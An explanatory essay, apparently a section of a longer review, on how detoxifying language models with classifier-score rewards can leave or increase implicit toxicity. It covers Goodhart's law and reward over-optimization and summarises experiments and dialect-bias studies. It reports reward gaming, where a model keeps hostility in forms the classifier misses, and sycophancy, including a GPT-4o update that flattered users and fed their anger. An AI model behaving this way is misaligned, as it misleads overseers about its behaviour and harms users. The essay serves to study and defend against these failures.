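Training here cuts total toxicity from 10% to 4.3%, but 98% of the remaining toxic text is implicit. Implicit toxicity rises slightly, only because the other texts make up a larger share of the output as explicit ones become rarer. This effect can't raise it above 4/94, or 4.26%.

The classifier would greatly overstate the improvement. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of outputs it flags would fall from 6% to 0.09%, a drop of more than 98%, while true toxicity would fall by 57%. Its miss rate on the model's toxic output would rise from 40% to 98%, even though the model hasn't learned any new way to hide hostility. A miss rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate afterwards.

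In practice, implicit texts don't all get the same score. If half of them scored 0.35 and the rest 0.05, the same training would reduce implicit toxicity from 4% to about 2.6%, and four-fifths of what remained would come from the low-scoring half. Partial detection therefore helps, but the implicit texts that remain are mostly the ones the classifier is worst at detecting.

### A second pressure towards harm

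A chatbot's reward rarely consists of a toxicity score alone. It usually includes the output of a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Suppose raters like it when a chatbot sides with an angry user, so the reward model adds 0.3 to the reward of both kinds of toxic reply. The table shows what the formula then predicts for two values of β.

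| Reward | β | Explicit | Implicit | Total toxic | Average classifier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | – | 6% | 4% | 10% | 0.101 |
| Classifier only | 0.2 | 0.09% | 4.25% | 4.3% | 0.051 |
| Classifier only | 0.1 | 0.001% | 4.26% | 4.3% | 0.050 |
| Classifier and hostility bonus | 0.2 | 0.35% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 0.053 |
| Classifier and hostility bonus | 0.1 | 0.01% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 0.050 |

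With the bonus and β at 0.2, implicit toxicity rises to four times its starting level, but the average classifier score falls by almost half. Someone who looked only at the score would struggle to tell this model from one whose toxicity had more than halved. Halving β makes almost no difference when the classifier is the whole reward, but with the bonus it raises implicit toxicity to 47%.

If the reward were the bonus alone, with β at 0.2, 33% of the model's output would be toxic (20% explicitly and 13% implicitly). Adding the classifier still cuts total toxicity by half, but it raises implicit toxicity from 13% to 16.6%, because some of the probability that explicit texts lose goes to implicit ones.

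A blind spot alone, then, hides the remaining harm, and toxicity grows only if something else in the reward favours it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes any given behaviour more common if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the starting model's replies that show the behaviour than over those that don't. In the example with β at 0.2, total toxicity grows if the hostility bonus is larger than about 0.18. The exponential also gives extra weight to extreme rewards, so a few hostile replies with very high rewards can make hostility more common even if the average reward for hostile replies is low.

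There is some evidence that human preferences can exert this kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which in their experiments meant agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. But these were factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show that raters reward hostility.

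OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a closer case, from a deployed chatbot. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. Although the company's offline tests had generally looked good, it withdrew the update within days. The post gives no figures for toxic replies, but a model that encourages anger may well endorse what an angry user says about other people, as some of the toxic replies that Wen and colleagues collected did.

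The second pressure can also come from the classifier's false positives, such as those Becker and colleagues found on texts containing the word "gay". Suppose that a friendly remark about gay people scores 0.4 and a politely contemptuous one scores 0.05. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the contemptuous remark relative to the friendly one by exp(1.75), or almost six. The easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty may be to stop mentioning gay people, but the remarks it still made about them would shift towards polite contempt.

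### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term for cases where optimization breaks down the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The worked example is one of these cases even without the bonus, because the correlation between the classifier's score and true toxicity falls from 0.76 for the starting model to 0.14 after training with β at 0.2, although the model becomes less toxic.

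Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, all of which can arise with toxicity scores:

- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Low-scoring texts include harmless ones and toxic ones that the classifier underrates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the original relationship. A classifier that learned from blunt comments on news sites may have to score long, courteous chatbot replies.
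- *Causal*: someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Hostility leads people both to swear and to express contempt, so removing the swear words lowers the score but leaves the contempt.
- *Adversarial*: another party with different aims exploits the proxy, as when someone rewords an insult to get it past a moderation system.

The worked example without the bonus needs only the regressional variant. It assumes that training changes how often the model writes each text but not the classifier's errors.

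These variants describe how a proxy fails but not how badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines these forms formally. In the weak form, the goal's average value stays below its maximum however hard one optimizes the proxy, and in the strong form it goes to its minimum. The paper also defines a benign form, in which the proxy becomes uninformative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

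The worked example is weak when the classifier is the whole reward, since toxicity can't fall below 4.26%. It is strong with the hostility bonus, because implicit texts then have the highest reward and approach 100% of the output as β approaches zero. The same would happen with a bonus of only 0.01, but at a β of 0.2 that bonus raises the odds of an implicitly toxic text, relative to a harmless one, by just 5%. The KL penalty can therefore limit the effect of a slight pressure towards harm.

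### Reward over-optimization

In reinforcement learning, researchers say that a model is over-optimized when its reward continues to rise while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the raters. The researchers had it label pairs of replies, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

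d(a − b log d)

under reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results.

The KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. The effect therefore resembled stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

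In the worked example with the hostility bonus, lowering β from a very high value first reduces total toxicity, from 10% to 8.9% at a β of about 0.84, because explicit texts disappear faster than implicit ones spread. Total toxicity then rises, passing 10% at a β of about 0.4 and reaching 16.9% at 0.2. A developer who checked true toxicity only early in training would see an improvement.

The gold model stood in for the people who supply the labels, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Much implicit toxicity is such a mismatch, since a gold model built from raters' labels will also miss what the raters missed. Optimization could then make backhanded compliments more common without lowering the gold reward.

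*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4 judging the quality of the replies, so training without an explicit score does not prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, they show that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

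√min{log M, K}.

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no reliable gain and risks over-optimization. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It implies steeply diminishing returns to data. When data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would increase the achievable gain by only about 40%.

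Their theory allows raters to make mistakes, but only random ones, which become less likely as the difference in quality grows. Raters who consistently overlook an insinuation don't fit this assumption, and more comparisons from them wouldn't help.

### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely. They model the reward as true quality plus an error and consider how often the error is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

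With a heavy-tailed error, a model's average reward can become arbitrarily large while the model barely changes and its true quality does not improve. The model behaves normally almost all the time but, with probability about c/t, produces an output whose reward is at least t. These rare outputs add about c to the average reward. Because such extreme errors were not very rare in the starting model, making them slightly more common adds little KL divergence, and the amount added approaches zero as t grows.

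Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward, such as a score between 0 and 1, prevents this catastrophe, because it limits how much training can change the odds between two outputs. By the formula for the optimum, if rewards differ by at most 1 and β is 0.2, training can multiply these odds by at most exp(5), or about 148. A developer who used the classifier's unbounded internal value would lose this guarantee, though the two reward models Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, meaning that very large rewards were suitably rare.

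Light-tailed error alone doesn't make a reward safe, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true quality if the error is both light-tailed and independent of quality. They think real reward models violate the independence condition, and that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but can be large only for mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high rewards then yields mediocre outputs, because only they can have errors that raise their reward by a large amount.

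Toxicity classifiers clearly violate independence. In the worked example, the score is about right for explicit and harmless texts but far too low for implicitly toxic ones, so the error depends on what the developer is trying to control. The hostility bonus multiplies the odds of an implicitly toxic text relative to a harmless one by 4.5, which is far below the limit of 148 but still quadruples implicit toxicity.

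### What the calculation leaves out

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. In practice, the algorithm can reward or penalize only the replies that the model writes during training. If the model would produce a certain kind of insult once in ten million replies, a training run with a few hundred thousand replies will probably never include it, whatever its reward. Limited exploration can thus prevent a hostility bonus from spreading new forms of contempt, but it can also leave in place explicit abuse that appears only after unusual prompts. He et al. add that the KL penalty itself makes a model less likely to find outputs that the starting model lacked.

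Korbak and colleagues therefore treat choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach it as separate possible failures. They also show that without a KL penalty, the best model writes only texts with the highest reward. If several texts tie, the reward doesn't determine how often the model should produce each one, and nothing preserves their original probabilities. A model that ended up producing only a few of these texts could then be less implicitly toxic than the formula predicts, or much more so.

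The formula also ignores generalization, which is probably a bigger gap. It adjusts the probability of each text according to that text's own reward, as if the model stored these probabilities separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its replies, so penalizing slurs also affects texts that contain none. The model might become less hostile in general, which would reduce implicit toxicity even though the classifier never detected it. It might instead learn to keep the hostility and change the wording. Both outcomes could produce the same scores during training, and only experiments can show which is more common (see the next section).

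The calculation assumes that each text has a fixed score and a fixed degree of harm, but a reply can be harmless after one message and toxic after another. "You're right, they should all go home" could be about tired colleagues or about immigrants. A classifier that reads only the reply gives it the same reward in both conversations, so training on that reward can't teach the model to agree in one and object in the other. A classifier that reads the whole conversation could score the two replies differently. The formula would still hold for each prompt, but the size of the blind spot would vary between prompts, and an average over one set of prompts might be a poor estimate for a chatbot whose users bring up different subjects.

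## Experiments that train or filter models by classifier score

To find out how detoxification changes a model's writing, someone has to read it. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, did this for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They made the model less toxic in three ways:

- *Filtering the training data.* They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents.
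- *Filtering the output.* The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt. The filter returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or else the one with the lowest score.
- *Steering.* In a method called PPLM (plug and play language models), a small classifier reads the model's internal state as it writes and pushes that state towards less toxic text.

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 short continuations, and the researchers counted the prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

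| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No detoxification | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

This measure makes toxicity look more common than it is in single outputs. If the 25 continuations were independent, a rate of 2.3% per continuation would produce the 44% in the first row.

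Human raters also found the detoxified versions less toxic. For each version, Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations, and at least three people judged each one with its prompt in view. The average human rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the strictest data filter reduced the average toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so the reduction for White-aligned English is uncertain.

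### What the remaining high scores meant

After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This would happen even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. In the first section's hypothetical table of 1,000 outputs, the classifier flagged 20 toxic texts and 19 harmless ones. If detoxification cut prevalence from 5% to 1%, the same classifier would flag 4 toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

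The false positives clustered around certain identity terms. Among the unfiltered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its texts. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of high-scoring texts contained it. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so not all of these flags were mistakes.

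Other errors had nothing to do with groups. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring texts from a heavily filtered model. Five of them, on subjects like beer, oysters and music lessons, contain a word like "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first letters happen to spell an ethnic slur.

This design was good for finding false positives but poor for finding implicit toxicity. High scores are rare after detoxification, so the researchers oversampled them and then weighted the ratings to compensate. Only 35% of the texts, about 105 per version, came from the lowest quarter of the score range, where polite contempt would usually fall. If 2% of low-scoring texts were implicitly toxic, a sample of 105 would contain about two of them and would have roughly a one in eight chance of containing none.

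The researchers also explicitly excluded subtle and statistical biases. Their instructions to raters listed stereotypes as a form of negativity about identity, but left it unclear whether sarcasm or a discriminatory political opinion counted as toxic. The human ratings therefore make a large overall increase in toxicity very unlikely, but raters could have missed a small increase in implicit toxicity.

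### Text about and by minority groups

False positives also affect what a detoxified model learns to write about. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, the average negative log probability it gives to each successive token in a real text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The strictest data filter increased the loss by 7% on the least toxic web pages and by 34% on the most toxic ones, which is partly the intended effect. But it also increased the loss more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups they compared, the loss increased most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted these better than sentences about European Americans.

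Loss can also hide a bias of this kind. Suppose that an output filter accepts texts about female actors with probability ε and rejects the rest. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(log ε) / n.

If the filter accepts only one in 10,000 texts about female actors, the model would almost never write about them, yet the loss on a 100-token text would rise by no more than 0.09. That is about half the increase that the data filter caused on the least toxic web pages.

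Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem with four methods of detoxifying OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, multiplied it by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. With GeDi, which uses a second language model to steer word choice, the ratio approached 400 at the strongest setting.

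Crowd workers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original and found less toxicity with every method. But the detoxified models often changed the subject, especially after prompts in African-American English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and much abuse mentions the group it attacks, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the names of groups with toxicity.

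To avoid disputed examples, the researchers also removed every labeled comment that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. This would have excluded a backhanded compliment that two raters in ten called toxic, so these methods had little chance to learn about insinuation.

Both studies show that detoxified models handle some groups' language worse, but not that the models became more contemptuous of those groups. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) come closer to that claim in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, where they write that detoxified models can even amplify social bias. They took 175 prompts that mentioned a man or a woman, made a second version of each with the gender reversed, and compared the continuations. One comparison used regard, a score for how favourably a text presents someone.

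The results are mixed. The gap in regard between the genders was 0.81 percentage points for GPT-2 and 0.87 with DExperts, which steers word choice during decoding and removed the most toxicity of the older methods. That gap fell slightly with PPLM and with further training on harmless text, but these two methods widened the gap in toxicity scores from 20.6 points to 27.4 and 25.1 respectively. DExperts left the toxicity gap almost unchanged. With so few prompts, the small differences in regard could easily be due to chance.

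Yang and colleagues also built a method that reduces toxicity and gender differences together. It cut the share of these prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 10%, and reduced the gender gap in regard scores to 0.24 points. Reducing toxicity therefore doesn't have to increase bias, at least by these automatic measures.

### Training with a classifier score as the only reward

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't test the prediction that a model trained against a classifier's score will keep the toxicity that classifier misses. The most direct test is a side experiment by Wen and colleagues. In their main experiment, they rewarded a model for implicit hostility as well as for a low score from the BAD classifier. To find out what each part of the reward contributed, they also trained a version with only the classifier's score and the KL penalty.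 This is ordinary detoxification, except that they had already taught the starting model to write implicitly toxic replies.

People judged 54.02% of the starting model's replies toxic, and 20.90% after training with the score alone. The miss rate, averaged over the same five classifiers as in the detection tests, rose from 76.67% to 86.34%. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of toxic replies per 100 that an average classifier catches and misses:

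| Model | Toxic | Caught | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 12.6 | 41.4 |
| Classifier score only | 20.9 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Score and reward for implicit hostility | 58.8 | 7.9 | 50.9 |

With the score alone, toxic replies that the classifier caught fell by 77%, while all toxic replies fell by 61%. Counting only the caught replies would therefore overstate the improvement, though missed toxic replies also fell by more than half.

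The last row of the table shows the opposite case. This model's average miss rate, 86.58%, is almost the same as that of the model trained on the score alone, but it produced nearly three times as many missed toxic replies. Compared with the starting model, it produced 37% fewer caught replies, while toxicity rose slightly, possibly by chance. The theory predicts this result when another part of the reward favours hostility, although here the researchers added that part on purpose.

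Training with the score alone worked better than it could have if the BAD classifier had a complete blind spot. If the toxic replies it missed had earned the same reward as harmless ones, their ratio to harmless replies should have stayed the same, according to the formula for the optimum. Before training, about 35 of every 100 replies were toxic ones that the classifier missed, and 46 were harmless. After training, 79 were harmless, and the classifier can't have missed more than the 21 that were still toxic. So the ratio fell by a factor of almost three, and possibly more.

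This could be because the classifier detects some implicit toxicity, or because the model became less hostile overall, as discussed in the previous section. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these two effects.

It is also uncertain how far the higher miss rate extends beyond the classifier used in training. Wen and colleagues give only the average miss rate across the five classifiers for this version of the model. The five rates rose by a total of 48 percentage points. BAD, the classifier used in training, started at 64%, so it can account for at most 36 of those points. The other four must account for at least 12, an average of at least 3 each. But only about 65 of the test replies were toxic after training, and chance could easily produce a 3-point difference in a sample that small.

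The experiment used one model, one reward classifier and one set of provocative test messages. The KL penalty also kept the model close to a starting point full of veiled insults. Neither the 61% fall nor the 10-point rise in the miss rate is a good estimate for a normal chatbot, which starts with much less implicit toxicity. The experiment does show that the share of toxicity that classifiers miss can rise while the total amount of toxicity falls.

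### Other experiments with toxicity rewards

Researchers had already used Perspective's score as a reward for ordinary models. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 write continuations, sorted them into five bands by score, and trained the model, with a KL penalty, to write text matching a given band's label. At test time, they always used the label for the least toxic band. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, by Perspective's score, fell from 52% to 3.5%.

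People then compared pairs of continuations, one from each model. They judged the detoxified model's text less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%, and had no preference in the rest. This is evidence of a real improvement, but they were asked which text was less rude or disrespectful, and a politely worded stereotype may not seem rude.

The human ratings also differed much less between detoxification methods than Perspective's scores did. An older method, further training on harmless text, left 36% of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, ten times as many as Quark. But when raters compared the two methods, they preferred each in 12% of pairs. Toxic text may have been too rare in single continuations from either model for such a comparison to detect the difference.

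Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave GPT-2 a reward after every sentence instead of one at the end. If P is Perspective's score, the reward for sentence j is

P(first j − 1 sentences) − P(first j sentences).

When these rewards are added up, everything cancels except the score of the empty text and the score of the whole reply. The total is therefore the same as with a single reward, apart from a constant, so training still doesn't penalize harm that the classifier misses. The model does gain information about which sentence was at fault. The highest score among four outputs per prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single reward at the end. People rated the outputs only in the paper's other experiment, on question answering. The toxicity result comes entirely from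 Perspective, the classifier that supplied the reward, so it can't measure how much harm the classifier missed.

*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) still uses the basic method in a detoxification experiment that closely follows an official example from a popular reinforcement learning library. One hate speech classifier supplies the reward and a different one measures the result. The second classifier guards against outputs that fool only the first, though both may miss the same insinuations.

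*Text Detoxification* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a different task, rewriting toxic sentences as harmless ones. Its reward combines a classifier's estimate that the new sentence is non-toxic with a measure of how well the sentence preserves the original meaning. If the original is contemptuous, a polite sentence expressing the same contempt would score well on both. This is a plausible example of the second pressure towards harm described in the previous section. The goal of preserving meaning is reasonable, since a rewriting tool that changed the meaning of everything would be useless, but careful human readers would be needed to tell how often the problem matters.

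Human ratings are not always careful enough to catch implicit toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026), which changes a model's internal activity instead of training it on a score, asked people to rate outputs for toxicity, including language that demeans people for their identity. The instructions warned that some outputs might be subtly toxic, but told raters who were unsure between two ratings to choose the one closer to their first impression. That is poor advice for finding harm that readers notice only on reflection.

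### Separate scores for explicit and implicit toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) scored the same outputs from Pythia-1B, a small open model, with one classifier for explicit toxicity and another for implicit toxicity. The first was Detoxify, which learned mostly from explicit examples, and the second was trained on ToxiGen's implicitly hateful statements. The table gives the share of prompts for which each classifier flagged at least one of 25 continuations, with the change from the original model in brackets.

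| Method | Explicit (Detoxify) | Implicit (ToxiGen classifier) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% (−24%) | 45.5% (−19%) |
| Remove documents that Detoxify flags | 35.7% (−40%) | 41.0% (−27%) |
| Train on human preferences | 43.3% (−27%) | 40.6% (−28%) |
| Steer word choice with a reward model | 13.8% (−77%) | 27.8% (−51%) |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% (−89%) | 23.0% (−59%) |

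The IF-Guide method estimates which words in the training data make toxic outputs more likely and trains the model not to predict them. It uses Detoxify to select examples of toxic output.

Every method lowered both the explicit and implicit toxicity scores. The explicit score fell by a larger proportion in every case except training on human preferences, where both fell by almost the same proportion. This is roughly what one would expect if models trained or filtered with a word list or an explicit-toxicity classifier keep the implicit toxicity it misses, while people who compare whole texts notice some of both kinds. The result is suggestive, but the comparison included only one preference-trained version of this model.

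The second column is also an imperfect measure of implicit toxicity. The ToxiGen classifier flags open abuse as well, and a similar classifier missed most of the toxic chatbot replies that Wen and colleagues collected. The ToxiGen classifier must also produce some false positives. Detoxification wouldn't necessarily remove these, so they could make its score fall more slowly even if implicit toxicity fell as fast as explicit toxicity. People did not rate the outputs, and continuations of at most 20 tokens leave little room for insinuation.

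Coalson and colleagues also looked for signs that toxicity remained inside the models. They chose 426 prompts for which the original model's most likely next word was toxic, and tracked that word's probability through the network's layers. In the model trained on human preferences, the probability rose much as it had in the original until the last three layers, and ended at 0.13 instead of 0.16. In the IF-Guide model, it never exceeded 0.004. So a detoxified model can keep most of its tendency towards a toxic word and suppress it only slightly in the last layers. The test covered openly toxic words, however, and extending the result to polite contempt would be a guess.

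### Guard models and safety judges as rewards

Developers now often use safety judges with broader policies than Perspective's. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of using such a judge to supply the reward. It studied harmful assistance (replies that help someone cause harm), so its results bear on toxicity only by analogy. But it measured the amount of missed harm separately from its share, which few studies do.

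Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. Lee and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and rewarded each reply to a harmful prompt with one minus this probability. On harmless and borderline prompts, they rewarded the models for not refusing. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, labelled the replies but did not influence training. The researchers then counted the harmful replies that Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence.

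By Qwen3Guard's labels, confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. Its share of the remaining harm rose in most runs. Wen and colleagues found the same combination with a different model, classifier and kind of harm (toxicity), so their result is less likely to be peculiar to one setup.

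The outcome was worse when the researchers turned Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. In both Llama runs with this reward, confidently passed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A reply with a 40% probability of harm then gets the same reward as one with a 1% probability, so training no longer discourages harm that Jev only partly detects. That explains why missed harm would persist, but not why it rose substantially. The reward for not refusing borderline prompts may have caused the increase, though it was also present in the runs where missed harm fell.

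HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, did not reveal the problem. With the yes-or-no reward, the share of its harmful requests that succeeded fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, even as harm that Jev confidently passed became more common during training.

Missed harm may also have increased when WildGuard, an open guard model, replaced Jev. With gpt-oss as the judge, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies in one of two runs. Most of the replies that accounted for the rise were partial refusals. Qwen3Guard labelled 18 of 310 such replies unsafe and showed no increase, so whether missed harm rose depends on which judge is right.

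The human ratings make these numbers less certain. Two people labelled 200 replies from two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Among replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13% were harmful by the final human label. The raters agreed poorly, with an overall kappa of 0.21, and never both called a confidently passed reply harmful. The other judges had therefore greatly overstated how much harm Jev missed. Nobody labelled replies from the yes-or-no or WildGuard runs, so the only evidence that missed harm increased there comes from language models.

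Stronger judges would not have solved the problem. People labelled ten of the confidently passed replies harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. This is a tiny sample of disputed cases, but it suggests that the missed harm was hard for language models in general to detect, not just for Jev.

### Does detoxification increase implicit toxicity?

There is almost no evidence that ordinary detoxification increases the amount of implicit toxicity. None of these experiments found such an increase in human ratings, and wherever people compared toxicity before and after, they found less afterward. There is better evidence that implicit toxicity makes up a larger share of the toxicity that remains, but this evidence comes mainly from one small experiment with an unusual starting model, automatic scores for another model, and an analogy with harmful assistance.

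The human studies aren't strong evidence that implicit toxicity never increases, because they mostly asked about toxicity in general, and a large fall in open abuse could outweigh a small rise in insinuation. To find such a rise, raters would need to label explicit and implicit toxicity separately in ordinary outputs from the same model before and after training. They would also need enough time and context to understand an allusion.

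They would also need far more text. Suppose that detoxification raised implicit toxicity from 2% of outputs to 3%. With random samples, an experiment would need about 3,800 outputs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. With three raters per output, that makes about 11,400 ratings for each version. Welbl and colleagues, whose human evaluation was careful by the standards of the field, collected roughly 900 ratings per version.

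## Overt and covert bias in models trained on human feedback

Chatbot developers rely less on toxicity scores than on human feedback, in which raters compare replies and reward models learn from their choices. This feedback is a large part of alignment training, which turns a model that only continues text (a base model) into one that follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Raters can easily reject a racist generalisation, but they cannot tell from any single reply that a model tends to suggest worse jobs for Black applicants. Training could therefore stop a model from making racist generalisations without removing the associations behind them.

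Researchers distinguish between overt and covert bias. Overt bias is what a model expresses when asked directly about a named group. Covert bias is an unfavourable association that appears in the model's choices when the question is indirect or doesn't name the group. Papers that borrow methods from psychology usually call these explicit and implicit bias. Neither is the same as toxic text, since a model can pick the worse job for someone without writing anything unkind.

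### The same message in two dialects

The best-known evidence concerns dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted matched guise, a sociolinguistic technique in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, with translations into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Both versions mean the same and neither mentions race, so any difference in how a model describes the two speakers must come from the dialect.

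The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares how models respond to tweets in African American English and in standard English. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence of the form "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. They counted an adjective as associated with African American English if it was more probable after the dialect version of a tweet than after the standard one. They used several wordings of the sentence, and also a second set of tweets that differed in meaning as well as dialect, which is less controlled but closer to real use. To measure overt bias, they used prompts that explicitly mentioned African Americans. The preprint lists the five strongest associations for each model, including OpenAI's GPT-3, which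 had no training on human feedback, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did.

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

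The last column ranks differences between dialects, so "lazy" may still be an unlikely description. The adjectives come from a series of studies of Americans' stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' covert associations agreed best with the human answers from 1933, and their overt associations with the answers from 2012. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the results.

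Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence to life in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Most of the data for these averages came from older models trained without human feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied only 12 of the 72 combinations of model, prompt and text set in the death-sentence test, though both showed a difference in the same direction. The percentages show that dialect affects the models' choices, but they don't predict the size of the effect in real use,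 because no court would decide a case this way.

To measure the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They scored how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2. The overt score rose from −0.22 to 1.05. (The journal version prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative value.) The covert score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

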